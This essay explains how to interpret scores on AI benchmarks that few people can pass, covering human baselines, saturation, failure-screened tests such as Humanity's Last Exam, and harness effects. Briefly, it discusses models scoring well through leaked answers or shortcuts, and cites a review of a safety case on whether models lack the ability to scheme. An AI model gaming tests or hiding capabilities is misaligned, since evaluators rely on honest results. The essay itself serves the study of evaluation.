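# Human-proof benchmarks: what a score shows when people cannot solve the test

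## What a human-proof benchmark is

A human-proof benchmark is a test for AI systems that few or no people can pass. Developers build such tests because easier ones no longer challenge their models. A high score may not show that a machine has overtaken humanity, even if it appears to. Much depends on which people tried the test, how long they had, why they failed and whether the marking was right, and the score includes none of this information.

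A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). A simple example is a test of 200 multiplications of one four-digit number by another, with thirty seconds for each and no paper. The 200 questions are the items, and the stored products are the answer key, which a person or a program uses to mark each response right or wrong. If 500 adults take the test, their average score is a human baseline, and it will be close to zero. With paper and an hour for each item, most of their failures would disappear. Pocket calculators all get every item right, so the test is saturated, meaning it is useless for choosing between them.

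A human baseline means little without the conditions under which it was measured. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and tools. They would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and measure what share of them a system outperforms. They concede that no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability, which is a serious limitation for very hard tests. If one adult in ten thousand can solve an item, a random sample of 500 has about a 95% chance of containing nobody who can.

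*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest level that anyone can reach on it in practice. People often use the word to mean that models have reached human level, but the paper rejects that usage because models can all pass the human baseline and still differ measurably. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce). The index equals 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error.

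Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-item test and the fifth best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, here 100, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The standard error is then about four points, R is about 0.5, and the index is about 0.78, which they class as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. The index can mislead on very hard tests because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models that all scored about 6% would also produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues warn against mistaking such a cluster for a solved task, and "saturated" is better reserved for scores near the maximum.

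### Proof against what?

The label "human-proof" is modeled on "Google-proof". O'Toole (2014), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, recorded that a trivia company used the older term for questions nobody could solve simply by typing them into the search engine. Players were still meant to find the answers by following research trails and pestering their friends and co-workers. AI researchers later adopted the term, which is the source of the "GP" in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

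"Human-proof" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. It means that people cannot solve the items under the test's conditions, though they might be able to solve them under other conditions.

"Human-proof" is more specific than "hard", which covers at least three situations: current models fail the items, most people fail them, or nobody has ever solved them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each seed question had to be easy for a person without special knowledge, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Of the models then tested, the five best got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when only consistent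 success across repeated runs and close variants of a question counted. These failures are evidence of how reliable models are, not of what people are unable to do.

Items that most people fail are often less impressive than they look. Nearly every adult would fail a routine exercise from a graduate chemistry course, mostly because they never studied chemistry, but a working chemist may solve it quickly. An open problem, by contrast, is a research question that has no known solution when it goes into the test, so even specialists haven't solved it. The builder has no answer to store and therefore needs a verifier, a procedure that can check a proposed answer without knowing it beforehand. FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of this kind.

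### Grades of "superhuman"

The word "superhuman" hides a similar question, which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put in four words: "compared to which humans?" A system might be

1. better than a typical person;
2. better than a typical specialist, meaning someone who practises the skill;
3. better than the best individual;
4. better than the best team or organisation;
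5. better than everyone so far, in that it does what no person or group has yet done.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. In *Position*, a paper on levels of artificial general intelligence, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for a test of English writing would include only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Their levels begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of that group, and they call a system "superhuman" only if it outperforms 100% of humans. In their view, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, meets that standard, but the chess computer Deep Blue is one level lower.

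The same system can rank very differently depending on which group of people it is compared with. A program that codes about as well as a first-year computing student would beat most of the general sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, but relatively few of the skilled adults whom Morris and colleagues would count.

At the extreme, Genewein and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Nobody will ever run that comparison. They also limit the experts to 2010 technology, because human performance keeps rising as tools improve.

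A system can surpass the typical specialist without beating the best individual, as an OpenAI model did at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals. The finals bring a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan each year, and in the heuristic division they compete to improve their results on an open-ended task. The model led that division for most of the ten hours and finished second, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It beat eleven of the twelve finalists, but Przemysław Dębiak finished about 9.5% ahead of it, by the scores in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

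A year later OpenAI won both divisions. In the algorithmic division, which asks for efficient ways to compute exact solutions, its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system solved more problems than the twelve human finalists combined, who left two of the five unsolved. The finalists competed alone, so the result doesn't show whether the system would have beaten them working as a team.

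In mathematics, AI systems have reached the top grade on particular problems. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups.

### Time and money

A contest result applies only to the time limit used. The 2026 heuristic contest lasted two days, and the organisers had picked a problem that they hoped would suit people. Dębiak guessed afterwards that humans would need at least a few more days to match the machine's score, though he stressed to Understanding AI that this was very uncertain. If he is right, the machine is better than the best programmers over two days but may not be over two weeks. Fatigue also puts people at a disadvantage against a model, which does not tire. Dębiak described himself as "barely alive" after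 his ten-hour win in 2025.

Time limits can also favour people. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's systems needed two to three days of computation and experts to translate the problems into formal language. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that at the 2025 contest its model worked from the official problem descriptions and earned 35 of 42 points within the 4.5-hour limit. That was a gold-medal score, but about 10% of the contestants also won gold and five of them had full marks, according to Dawn (2025). The model therefore beat the typical contestant but not the best ones, who were teenagers rather than professional mathematicians. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the 2026 olympiad, a score that can only tie with that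 of a pupil who also gets everything right.

An AI system can use more resources than a person in the same number of hours. OpenAI's system at the 2026 finals ran inside a small harness, software that let it use more computing power during the contest. Human finalists have no comparable way to do more thinking per hour. Reporting the cost of computing makes the comparison easier. Sakana AI reported that its agent won an AtCoder optimization contest against 804 people using $1,300 of computing, which readers can compare with the cost of a good programmer's time. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring speed as well as accuracy, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

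### Why the tests became harder

Benchmark builders began writing tests that people fail because leading models were already doing so well on tests that people can pass. MMLU, released in 2020, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law, and much of the material is taught in schools and universities. Several leading models now score above 90 on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer include it. Model developers may also drop a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons, according to the same survey, so a missing score does not by itself prove saturation.

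Benchmarks of expert questions came next, first GPQA and then Humanity's Last Exam, which collected questions from specialists around the world. Akhtar and colleagues found some evidence that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better, whereas keeping the test data private made little difference. The benchmarks they compared differ in age, and older ones are more often saturated, so the size of the benefit of expert curation is uncertain.

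By May 2026 this approach was failing too. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark. The tasks are text only, take an expert hours rather than weeks, and have answers that are easy to grade, and human experts do better on them than models. The essay calls this recipe obsolete and gives GPQA, by then clearly saturated, as the emblematic case. Models have caught up with experts on short written tasks with checkable answers, so benchmark builders can find very few tasks that meet all four requirements.

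The proposed remedy is to give up at least one of them. A builder can add pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and had models match each part to the manual step that first uses it. Top models scored around 40%, though the task seems to take a person well under half an hour. Builders can also set much longer tasks, such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers use. Or they can have human judges grade work that can't be marked with a simple answer key, as the olympiad's official judges did in 2025. People can still do all three kinds of task, but the tests cost more to build or mark.

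Only the remaining option, giving up the experts' superiority, leads to human-proof benchmarks. Epoch AI chose this option for FrontierMath: Open Problems, so it has an interest in recommending it. The essay also counts many optimization tasks as human-proof, such as making a numerical program run faster. Some of these tasks have a human result, but a model can keep improving after passing it, and the scores can still distinguish between models.

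Giving up the experts removes a check on the test items. An expert who solved an item showed that it was solvable, and usually that the answer key was right. When nobody solves it, the item may be beyond human ability, or it may be badly worded, the key may be wrong, or the people who tried may have had too little time or the wrong training. The human score is zero in every case. What must we know about a test's difficulty before we can treat its scores as evidence about people?

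## What a high or low score can show

A high score is evidence that a system is superhuman only if a superhuman system would be more likely to get it than one that is not, so we must know how likely people are to get the same score. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way.

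Suppose a model solves 6 of 10 items in a specialist field. If a system solves each item independently with probability p, its chance of solving exactly six is 210 × p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴, where 210 is the number of ways to choose six items from ten. If a superhuman system (one better than the field's specialists) solves each item with probability 0.8, it will score exactly six about 8.8% of the time.

If specialists solve each item with probability 0.2, a system that only matches them will score six out of ten about 0.55% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 16, which favours "superhuman". If specialists solve each item with probability 0.6, a system that matches them will get that score about 25% of the time. The ratio is then about 0.35, so the same score from the same model counts against "superhuman" by about 3 to 1. Without the specialists' solve rate, nobody can compute the ratio or tell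 whether it is above or below 1.

A likelihood ratio of 16 multiplies the odds a reader gave the claim before the test by 16, so a claim that started out unlikely can remain unlikely. A reader who began at 1 to 100 should move to 16 to 100, which is a probability of about 14%.

### Other routes to a right answer

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that the top of the fraction, the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, is usually close to 1 in a sensitive test, so the strength of the evidence depends on the bottom, the chance of seeing the result if the claim is false. They point out that a language model can answer correctly through real ability, but also by recalling memorised answers or using a shortcut.

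In the earlier case, specialists solve each item with probability 0.2. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a model no better than the specialists was trained on the test's answers, and such training lets it solve each item with probability 0.6, the ratio's denominator rises from 0.55% to about 3%. The ratio then falls from 16 to about 3, so a modest suspicion of leakage removes most of the evidence the score provided. Leakage also weakens the comparison with people because, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes, a model that has seen the exam is not in the position of a person taking it for the first time.

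Shortcuts weaken the evidence in a similar way. Each success on these items favours "superhuman" by 4 to 1, so ten independent successes would favour it by about a million to one. If a single trick solves all ten items, the ten successes together favour it by only 4 to 1.

The figure of 0.8 was also an assumption, since nobody has a known superhuman system to measure it on. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) weighs evidence by the same comparison but gives no point estimates in its main text, partly because such probabilities are highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. Leaving out point estimates seems wise for real benchmarks. The arithmetic is still useful for identifying which missing number matters most, and on a human-proof benchmark it is usually the human one.

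### Why people fail

A measured human score supplies the missing value in the formula, but it doesn't show why people failed. People may fail an item for at least eight reasons, and a machine's success means something different for each one.

| Why people fail | Example | What a machine's success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Too many fields | An exam covers both Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird anatomy | Wider knowledge than one person has |
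| Too little time | People get thirty seconds for a page of algebra | Speed |
| Tedious calculation | The task is to multiply two 50-digit numbers by hand | Accuracy over many simple steps |
| Few people ever tried | An obscure question has sat in one old paper | Perhaps only that somebody has now made an effort |
| Missing information | The answer depends on an unpublished table | Access to the table, or a lucky guess |
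| Ill-posed question | Two readings are equally sensible | The same choice of reading as the question's author |
| Wrong answer key | The key gives 12 and the true answer is 14 | The same mistake as the author, or a leaked key |
| Real depth | The solution needs an idea that able people have looked for and not found | Ability beyond that of the people who tried |

Wide knowledge, speed and accuracy are real advantages, and a machine can be superhuman in any of them. But *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that computers have been superhuman at information retrieval and complex calculation for decades without anyone treating this as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the full range of human intellectual work.

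A researcher can often find out why people fail an item by giving them a week, a computer, a colleague from the other field or the missing table, and checking whether they still fail. Depth is inferred only when none of these helps, so any claim of depth is provisional. A broken item can be mistaken for a deep one, because even specialists with unlimited time will be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

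Lack of effort is harder to rule out, even for famous problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that most mathematicians believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it, whereas the counterexample used algebraic number theory, a different part of mathematics. The essay argues that an expert in that area who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that nobody with that background had a reason to look.

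This judgement relies on hindsight, and once a solution is known, it is easy to name the people who could have found it. Still, how long a problem has been open is a poor measure of its difficulty if hardly anyone spent that time on the right approach.

### An exam in a hundred fields

Everyone can fail an exam because it covers too many fields, even if every item is easy for specialists in its field. For example, if an exam has 100 fields with ten items each, and every specialist solves 95% of the items in their own field and 5% of the rest, each specialist scores about 6% overall, far below a pass mark of 50%.

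Now suppose a model scores 70% in every field. It beats the best individual by 64 points but does worse than the relevant specialist in all 100 fields. The model is therefore better than any individual human at the exam as a whole, but it is still a mediocre chemist. A hundred specialists who each answered the ten items in their own field would together score 95%.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, is the closest real counterpart to a human-proof benchmark. Each question has a known solution, so at least one person could answer it when it was added. *ReThinker* (2026) puts the average accuracy of human experts on the exam above 90%. No single person could plausibly score that high on the whole exam, so the figure makes sense only for experts answering questions in their own fields. If the figure is roughly right, a model that scores 44% is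 far behind those experts in their own fields, though each of them would do badly in the other subjects.

Elon Musk's company xAI reported a score of that size when it launched its model Grok 4 in July 2025. The model scored 25.4% on its own, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% in a version that uses several agents at once, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. At the launch, Musk called the model's academic ability "better than Ph.D. level in every subject, no exceptions" (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*).

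The exam score can't show that a model is "better than Ph.D. level" in "every subject." Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, so a model that answered every mathematics question correctly and no others would score 41%. Supporting the claim would require a separate result for each subject and the scores of people with doctorates in it. Musk also said that Grok 4 could get near-perfect results on the GRE in every subject, but students take the GRE to get into graduate school, so it doesn't test what they know when they finish.

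*AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney, January 2026) warns against treating a high score on the exam as evidence of broader ability. Riemer and Peter argue that a student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. Nobody can assume this of a model, which may give correct legal answers but be unable to counsel a nervous client. They compare the mistake to concluding that a calculator understands mathematics because it is fast. They also quote the exam's creators, who wrote that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

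Experiments can test whether a score predicts anything beyond the test, and the answer can differ from one use to another. Riemer and Peter therefore go too far when they add that, for AI, the test measures only performance on the test itself. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that each step from a benchmark to a practical claim needs its own evidence, as does each connection between steps. A high score on legal questions may be good evidence about further questions of the same type, but it is much weaker evidence about a product built on the model, and weaker still about a law firm's finished work after human review. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how they had built them, but researchers later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

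There is still a gap between how models do on tests and how they do at jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The case for breadth

A good reply to the hundred-field argument is that breadth is itself an important ability. Nobody can be a competent chemist, classicist and topologist, so a machine that can manage 70% in all three fields is something new. Musk also made a claim of this kind when he said, as Engadget reported, that Grok 4 was "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". This is easier to defend than "every subject, no exceptions", because a graduate student taking the whole of Humanity's Last Exam would surely score far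 below 44%.

The Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) takes a similar view, saying that superhuman AI has already arrived if "superhuman" means "better than most humans". Its writer, who attended two Ivy League schools, reached this view after failing to answer any of a set of sample academic questions. The word is commonly used this way, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that on many benchmarks it means only that a model has beaten average human accuracy. The claim is true on that definition, but beating people at subjects they never studied is a low bar, and the Center's article adds that a good exam score doesn't show that a model can do useful independent research.

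The unit distance result is a better argument for breadth. A human solution would have required someone who knew algebraic number theory and had a reason to work on a geometry problem. A model that knows both fields doesn't depend on the two kinds of expert happening to meet. If many open problems can be solved with a technique from another field, a broad system could solve a lot of them without knowing any one field better than its specialists.

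A high total on a hundred-field exam doesn't show that a system can combine knowledge from different fields. Most of the questions fall within a single field, and a model could answer those without connecting two subjects. Testing that ability takes questions that require two subjects at once. The fair human comparison for such questions is a small team trained in both subjects, since a specialist in one would lack the necessary knowledge of the other. A score of 70% in all 100 fields would therefore show that one system covers more fields than any individual can, but not whether it can combine what it knows. It would also be evidence against the claim that the system is better than specialists at their own subjects.

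### Low scores

It is just as easy to read too much into a low score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests players on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores them by how few actions they need compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, although the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

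Part of the explanation was the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the model was still behind people, but by much less than the official result indicated.

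OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding fault with a test on which its model did badly, but ARC Prize then found a similar effect. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the more favourable harness, well above its best result in the standard one. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions. That is a good reason to use it for comparing models, but a low score with it is poor evidence that a model can't learn the games.

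Mixing the two harnesses produces errors in the other direction. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so without a caveat. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but makes no such claim, and said when it launched the benchmark that a saturated score would not be proof of AGI.

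Psychologists have long distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Models can fail for similarly mundane reasons, such as the format of the prompt or a limit on the length of the answer. In the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues collected, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a model that misreads a picture may still be able to count.

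The chance of a faulty set-up limits how strongly a score of zero can count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model solves none of ten items. If the harness works, a model that has the ability and solves each item with probability 0.8 would score zero about once in ten million attempts. But if there is a one in ten chance that the harness stops even an able model from solving anything, an able model will score zero at least a tenth of the time. The likelihood ratio against the ability is then at most 10 to 1, and adding more items to the test won't raise that limit.

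For the same reason, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* treats poor results as limited evidence of inability. The review considered tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. It found moderate support for the claim that current models don't reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weak support for the claim that they lack the basic ability in real use.

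High and low scores have different limits. If a model solves an item whose answer hasn't leaked, it can solve that item, even if it failed many times before. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may later solve the item with a better harness. But a success doesn't show whether people could solve the item too, and improving the harness won't show that either.

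## Choosing items that current models fail

A builder can make a very hard test without trying it on people, usually by applying a failure screen, which keeps only the items that chosen AI models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), on which Grok 4 scored 44%, is a well-documented example.

### Building Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised the exam. They described it first in a preprint and then, with a consortium of contributors, in the *Nature* paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become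 a co-author.

Each question had to be original, unambiguous, solvable and hard to look up. It needed either a short exact answer or a list of at least five options, and the contributor had to supply a full solution. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction.

Contributors first had to show that current models failed their questions. They entered each question on the project's website, which tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without pictures were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. If a question asked for an exact answer, every model had to fail. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

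Contributors could also revise a question and try again. The guidelines encouraged them to change details, such as the number of options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is sensible because a lucky guess shouldn't disqualify a good question, but repeated attempts also let easier questions through. If the models all fail a question one time in ten, a contributor who tries five slightly different versions has a 41% chance of finding at least one that they all fail.

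Only questions that passed the screen went to human reviewers, who had graduate degrees in their fields. Each question received one to three reviews, which the contributor used to improve it. Organisers and a group of trained reviewers then made the final selection. The process produced about 6,000 candidates, which supplied the 2,500 public questions and a private set. The organisers withhold the private set to detect models that have merely learned the public questions.

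The public set has changed since its release. It had 3,000 questions in an early version of the preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers later asked the public to report errors and removed faulty questions. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those that were easy to find online. Scale AI replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool.

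### Low scores by design

The first published scores were very low. Four of the models below had taken part in the screen and four had not.

| Model | In the screen? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
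| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The *Nature* paper acknowledges that these scores are low partly by design. A model will do badly on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The screened models still scored above zero, mainly because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

Suppose half the questions in a pool are impossible for a model, and it solves each question in the other half 30% of the time. Its score on the whole pool is 15%. The builder runs the model once and throws out every question it gets right. Of every 100 questions, all 50 impossible ones remain, along with about 35 of the others (0.7 × 50). If the same model takes these 85 questions again, it will solve about 10.5 of them (0.3 × 35), a score of about 12%.

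The model's score on these questions has risen from 0% to 12%, although the model has not changed. In general, if p is the model's chance of solving an item, its expected score when retested on the items it failed is the average of p(1 − p) over the original pool divided by the average of 1 − p. Requiring more failures before keeping an item makes the increase smaller. With five failed attempts instead of one, the model in the example would score about 4% on the remaining items.

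Guessing can also raise scores slightly. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice, so a program that picked options at random and got everything else wrong could score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. The organisers warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress", and a rise from 3% to 5% would be one of these small inflections.

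A screen can also make comparisons between models unfair. For example, two models might each solve a different half of a pool of items. If the builder removes the items the first model solves, that model will score 0% on the remaining items and the second will score 100%, though they were equally good on the original pool.

HLE shows little sign of such a large distortion. Grok 2 was not used to screen the questions but did about as badly as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the text questions, compared with 7.8% for o1. Models of that generation evidently failed many of the same questions. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It scored 18.6% on the mathematics questions, compared with 7.4% for o1. It may have been better at mathematics, or it may have benefited from not being used in the screening.

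The screen probably also makes HLE overstate how overconfident these models are on ordinary questions. Each model stated how sure it was of each answer, and for most models the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was above 70 percentage points. The *Nature* paper takes this to mean that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them. But the screen can create such a gap even for a well-calibrated model. A model that is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but if a builder keeps only the 20 questions it failed, the same model will show 80% confidence and no correct answers.

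### How hard is it for people?

A failure screen shows that questions were difficult for particular models at one date. HLE's questions passed the screen because six models from 2024 failed them, regardless of how many people could answer them. *Don't Panic*, a Texas A&M article about a computer scientist there who wrote 73 of HLE's public questions, says "the point wasn't to stump humans." The questions that Kelly and colleagues collected are easy for people, yet models still get some of them wrong.

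*Humanity's Last Exam* warns that questions that stump models "could simply be adversarial to models without testing advanced knowledge", so the organisers added human review. But reviewers judged difficulty by reading a question, usually in three to five minutes, and did not have to solve it if that would take more than five. They could accept a question below graduate level if the models had failed it. A favourable review is therefore a useful, informed opinion that a question is hard, but it doesn't show what share of specialists would get it right.

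The main text and methods of the *Nature* paper include no human baseline. The closest they come is an audit in which students from leading American universities worked through samples of 200 questions in full to find mistakes. The paper reports how often experts disagreed with the answer key, not what share of the questions people solved.

The paper nevertheless describes a "marked gap" between the models and "the expert human frontier". Its evidence for expert performance is that an expert wrote each question and supplied a solution, but people have an advantage on questions they wrote themselves. Another specialist in the same field might fail most of them.

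The HLE preprint reports no human score, but other papers have supplied figures or descriptions of their own. *ReThinker* gives an expert average of over 90% and cites only the preprint. The preprint does contain the phrase "over 90% accuracy", but it refers to models' performance on MMLU, so the number may be a mix-up. *SCOPE* (2025) gives almost the opposite impression, describing HLE's questions as "calibrated to be challenging even for domain experts", but it offers no measurement either. The 90% figure has no known origin, so it isn't a sound human baseline.

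### The rise in scores

Models released after the exam soon scored much higher. The *Nature* paper reports 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5, though only 7.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet. In February 2026, Texas A&M put the best models at around 40% to 50%, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The preprint's January 2025 forecast, that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year, was close.

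The rebound cannot explain a rise of this size. None of these models was used in the screen, and o1, which was, scored only 8% on the finished exam. Most of the increase probably reflects better models, but some may come from leakage, because the questions and answers have been public since the release. The organisers list the later models separately because their developers had access to the dataset.

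Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the tests behind a widely used index of model ability, now lists the full exam as a legacy evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The index instead uses HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, so 60% on HLE-Diamond would not by itself show progress from 50% on the original.

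According to the *Nature* paper, a high score on the original would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions". This is reasonable if "expert-level" describes the questions, but a comparison with experts would need an expert baseline, which is missing.

### The case for failure screens

Failure screens are still a good way to find out which models are better, because they remove the easy items that saturate a test and so leave room for scores to rise. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a simple formula for an item's power to separate the best models, φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far leaks or targeted training have spoiled the item.

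An item cannot separate models if they all solve it or all fail it. A simple measure of how well an item separates them is p(1 − p), where p is again the chance of solving it. This equals 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.03 when p is 3% or 97%. If HLE's questions had all been equally hard, the exam would have been about as uninformative at release, when GPT-4o scored 3%, as a test on which models score 97%. It would have become far more informative as scores approached 50%. A failure screen removes items that are too easy but keeps those that are too hard, so scores on a new test are likely to start near the bottom of the scale.

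Esposito and Zhang put item difficulty on the same scale as the ability of AI models, but they also describe it as the chance that a competent human expert answers correctly at the first attempt. These are different quantities, and a failure screen measures only how models do. Their argument is a good reason to choose items near the limit of what models can do, but it gives no reason to think those items are also near the limit for people.

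Screens also save time. Six models can answer a question in minutes, whereas six specialists could take days, even if the builder can find six who know the subject. Writing the questions is still expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a useful item rises ever faster as models improve, because fewer people can write one. But once the questions are written, every model can take them and a program can mark the answers with the same key, so different companies' scores are fairly easy to compare when the tools and settings match.

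The method is older than HLE. For Adversarial NLI, a 2020 test of whether one sentence follows from another, people wrote examples to fool the best model at the time, and researchers then repeated the process with stronger models. One objection, also older than HLE, is that such test sets leave out whatever the chosen model already does well. If a model solves every algebra question and half of the geometry questions, only the geometry questions it failed stay in the test. The builder may still call the result a mathematics test, but a later model could become unable to do algebra without its score falling.

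The objection matters less for ranking the best models than for describing what any of them can do. A benchmark's builder could answer much of it by keeping a random sample of the rejected questions and reporting scores on them separately. HLE's contributors had already written thousands of questions that were rejected. A sample of these would have shown how much the screening lowered each model's score, and people could have answered the same questions.

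## Telling hard items from broken ones

Selecting questions that solvers fail also selects broken questions, which may have a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or no solution. An easy question with a wrong key can look harder than a hard question, because competent solvers are marked wrong every time, whereas someone occasionally solves the hard question.

### How a screen collects wrong keys

Suppose a pool contains N items and a share π of them have wrong keys. If a share c of these wrongly keyed items survive the screen, the survivors include πcN of them. If a share f of all the items survive, there are fN survivors altogether. Dividing the first number by the second gives θ, the share of survivors with wrong keys:

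θ = πc/f

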